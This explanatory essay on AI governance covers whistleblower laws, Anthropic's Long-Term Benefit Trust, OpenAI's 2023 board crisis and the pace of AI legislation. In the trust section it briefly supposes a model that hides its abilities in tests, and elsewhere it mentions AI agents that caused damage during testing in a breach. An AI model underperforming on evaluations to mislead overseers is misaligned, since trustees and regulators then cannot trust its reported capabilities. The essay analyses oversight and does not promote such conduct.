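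Leading the Future, a political group that set out to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and groups that favor AI safety had become a major source of campaign money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

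### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who sees managers ignore a danger can warn a regulator, but doing so may end their career. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, and some also pay a reward. These laws give power to individual employees and to whoever receives their warnings. A draft federal law from June 2026 included such protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

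Company policies are a poor substitute. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published theirs, and even the best policies score at or near zero on standards for investigating a complaint. Meta's written policy looks reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it.

There is good evidence from other industries that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck et al., 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41 percent of the cases in healthcare, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The result also may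 not carry over to AI, because fraud leaves invoices that a court can examine, while an AI danger may be a matter of opinion.

Protection also helps only if somebody inside the company recognizes the danger and disagrees with the decision. Some of the employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account apparently did, but the staff who let OpenAI's hacking test continue probably didn't, since they seem to have thought nothing was wrong.

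### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to limit investors' influence by changing who chooses its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven founders hold through a company carries 50.1 percent of the vote. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, Anthropic also consulted the trust about policy changes and gave it reports on each model's dangers and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no other company with a comparably clear oversight body outside the board.

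It is hard to say what difference the trust makes. Anthropic leads both ratings and has paused releases, but it also dropped its strictest promise about training in February 2026. Neither decision shows whether the trustees pushed for it, tried to stop it or went along. Anthropic could make the trust easier to judge by publishing a yearly list of the decisions the trustees reviewed and any objections they raised. The trustees also depend on the company's own reports, so a model that hides its abilities in tests could mislead them too.

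OpenAI's history suggests that a board's formal control can fail when the board tries to use it. In November 2023 the directors of its nonprofit parent, who had no duty to put investors first, fired Sam Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had complained about his candor, not a failed safety test, and had explained themselves badly. But trustees who wanted to halt a profitable model could face a similar revolt, unless the staff agreed with them.

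### How much delay matters

New institutions take time to build. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act has just one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. California, New York and Illinois have moved faster and already passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

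Delay is less alarming if AI changes society slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that AI is transformative but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They want institutional reform, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense.

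Their argument fits harms that spread as people adopt AI, such as those from a bad hiring tool. It fits the Hugging Face breach less well, because those agents did their damage while still in testing. Lawmakers could therefore start with rules for internal testing and address slower-moving problems later. The SAFE AI Act already does something like this, since its emergency orders to halt a model become available almost immediately.

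Kapoor and his colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Judging whether a company has good reasons to release a model is an open-ended task, so regulators will probably need skilled people for it even if software does most of the testing. The backlog of software flaws waiting for volunteers to fix them shows that resilience also requires skilled people.
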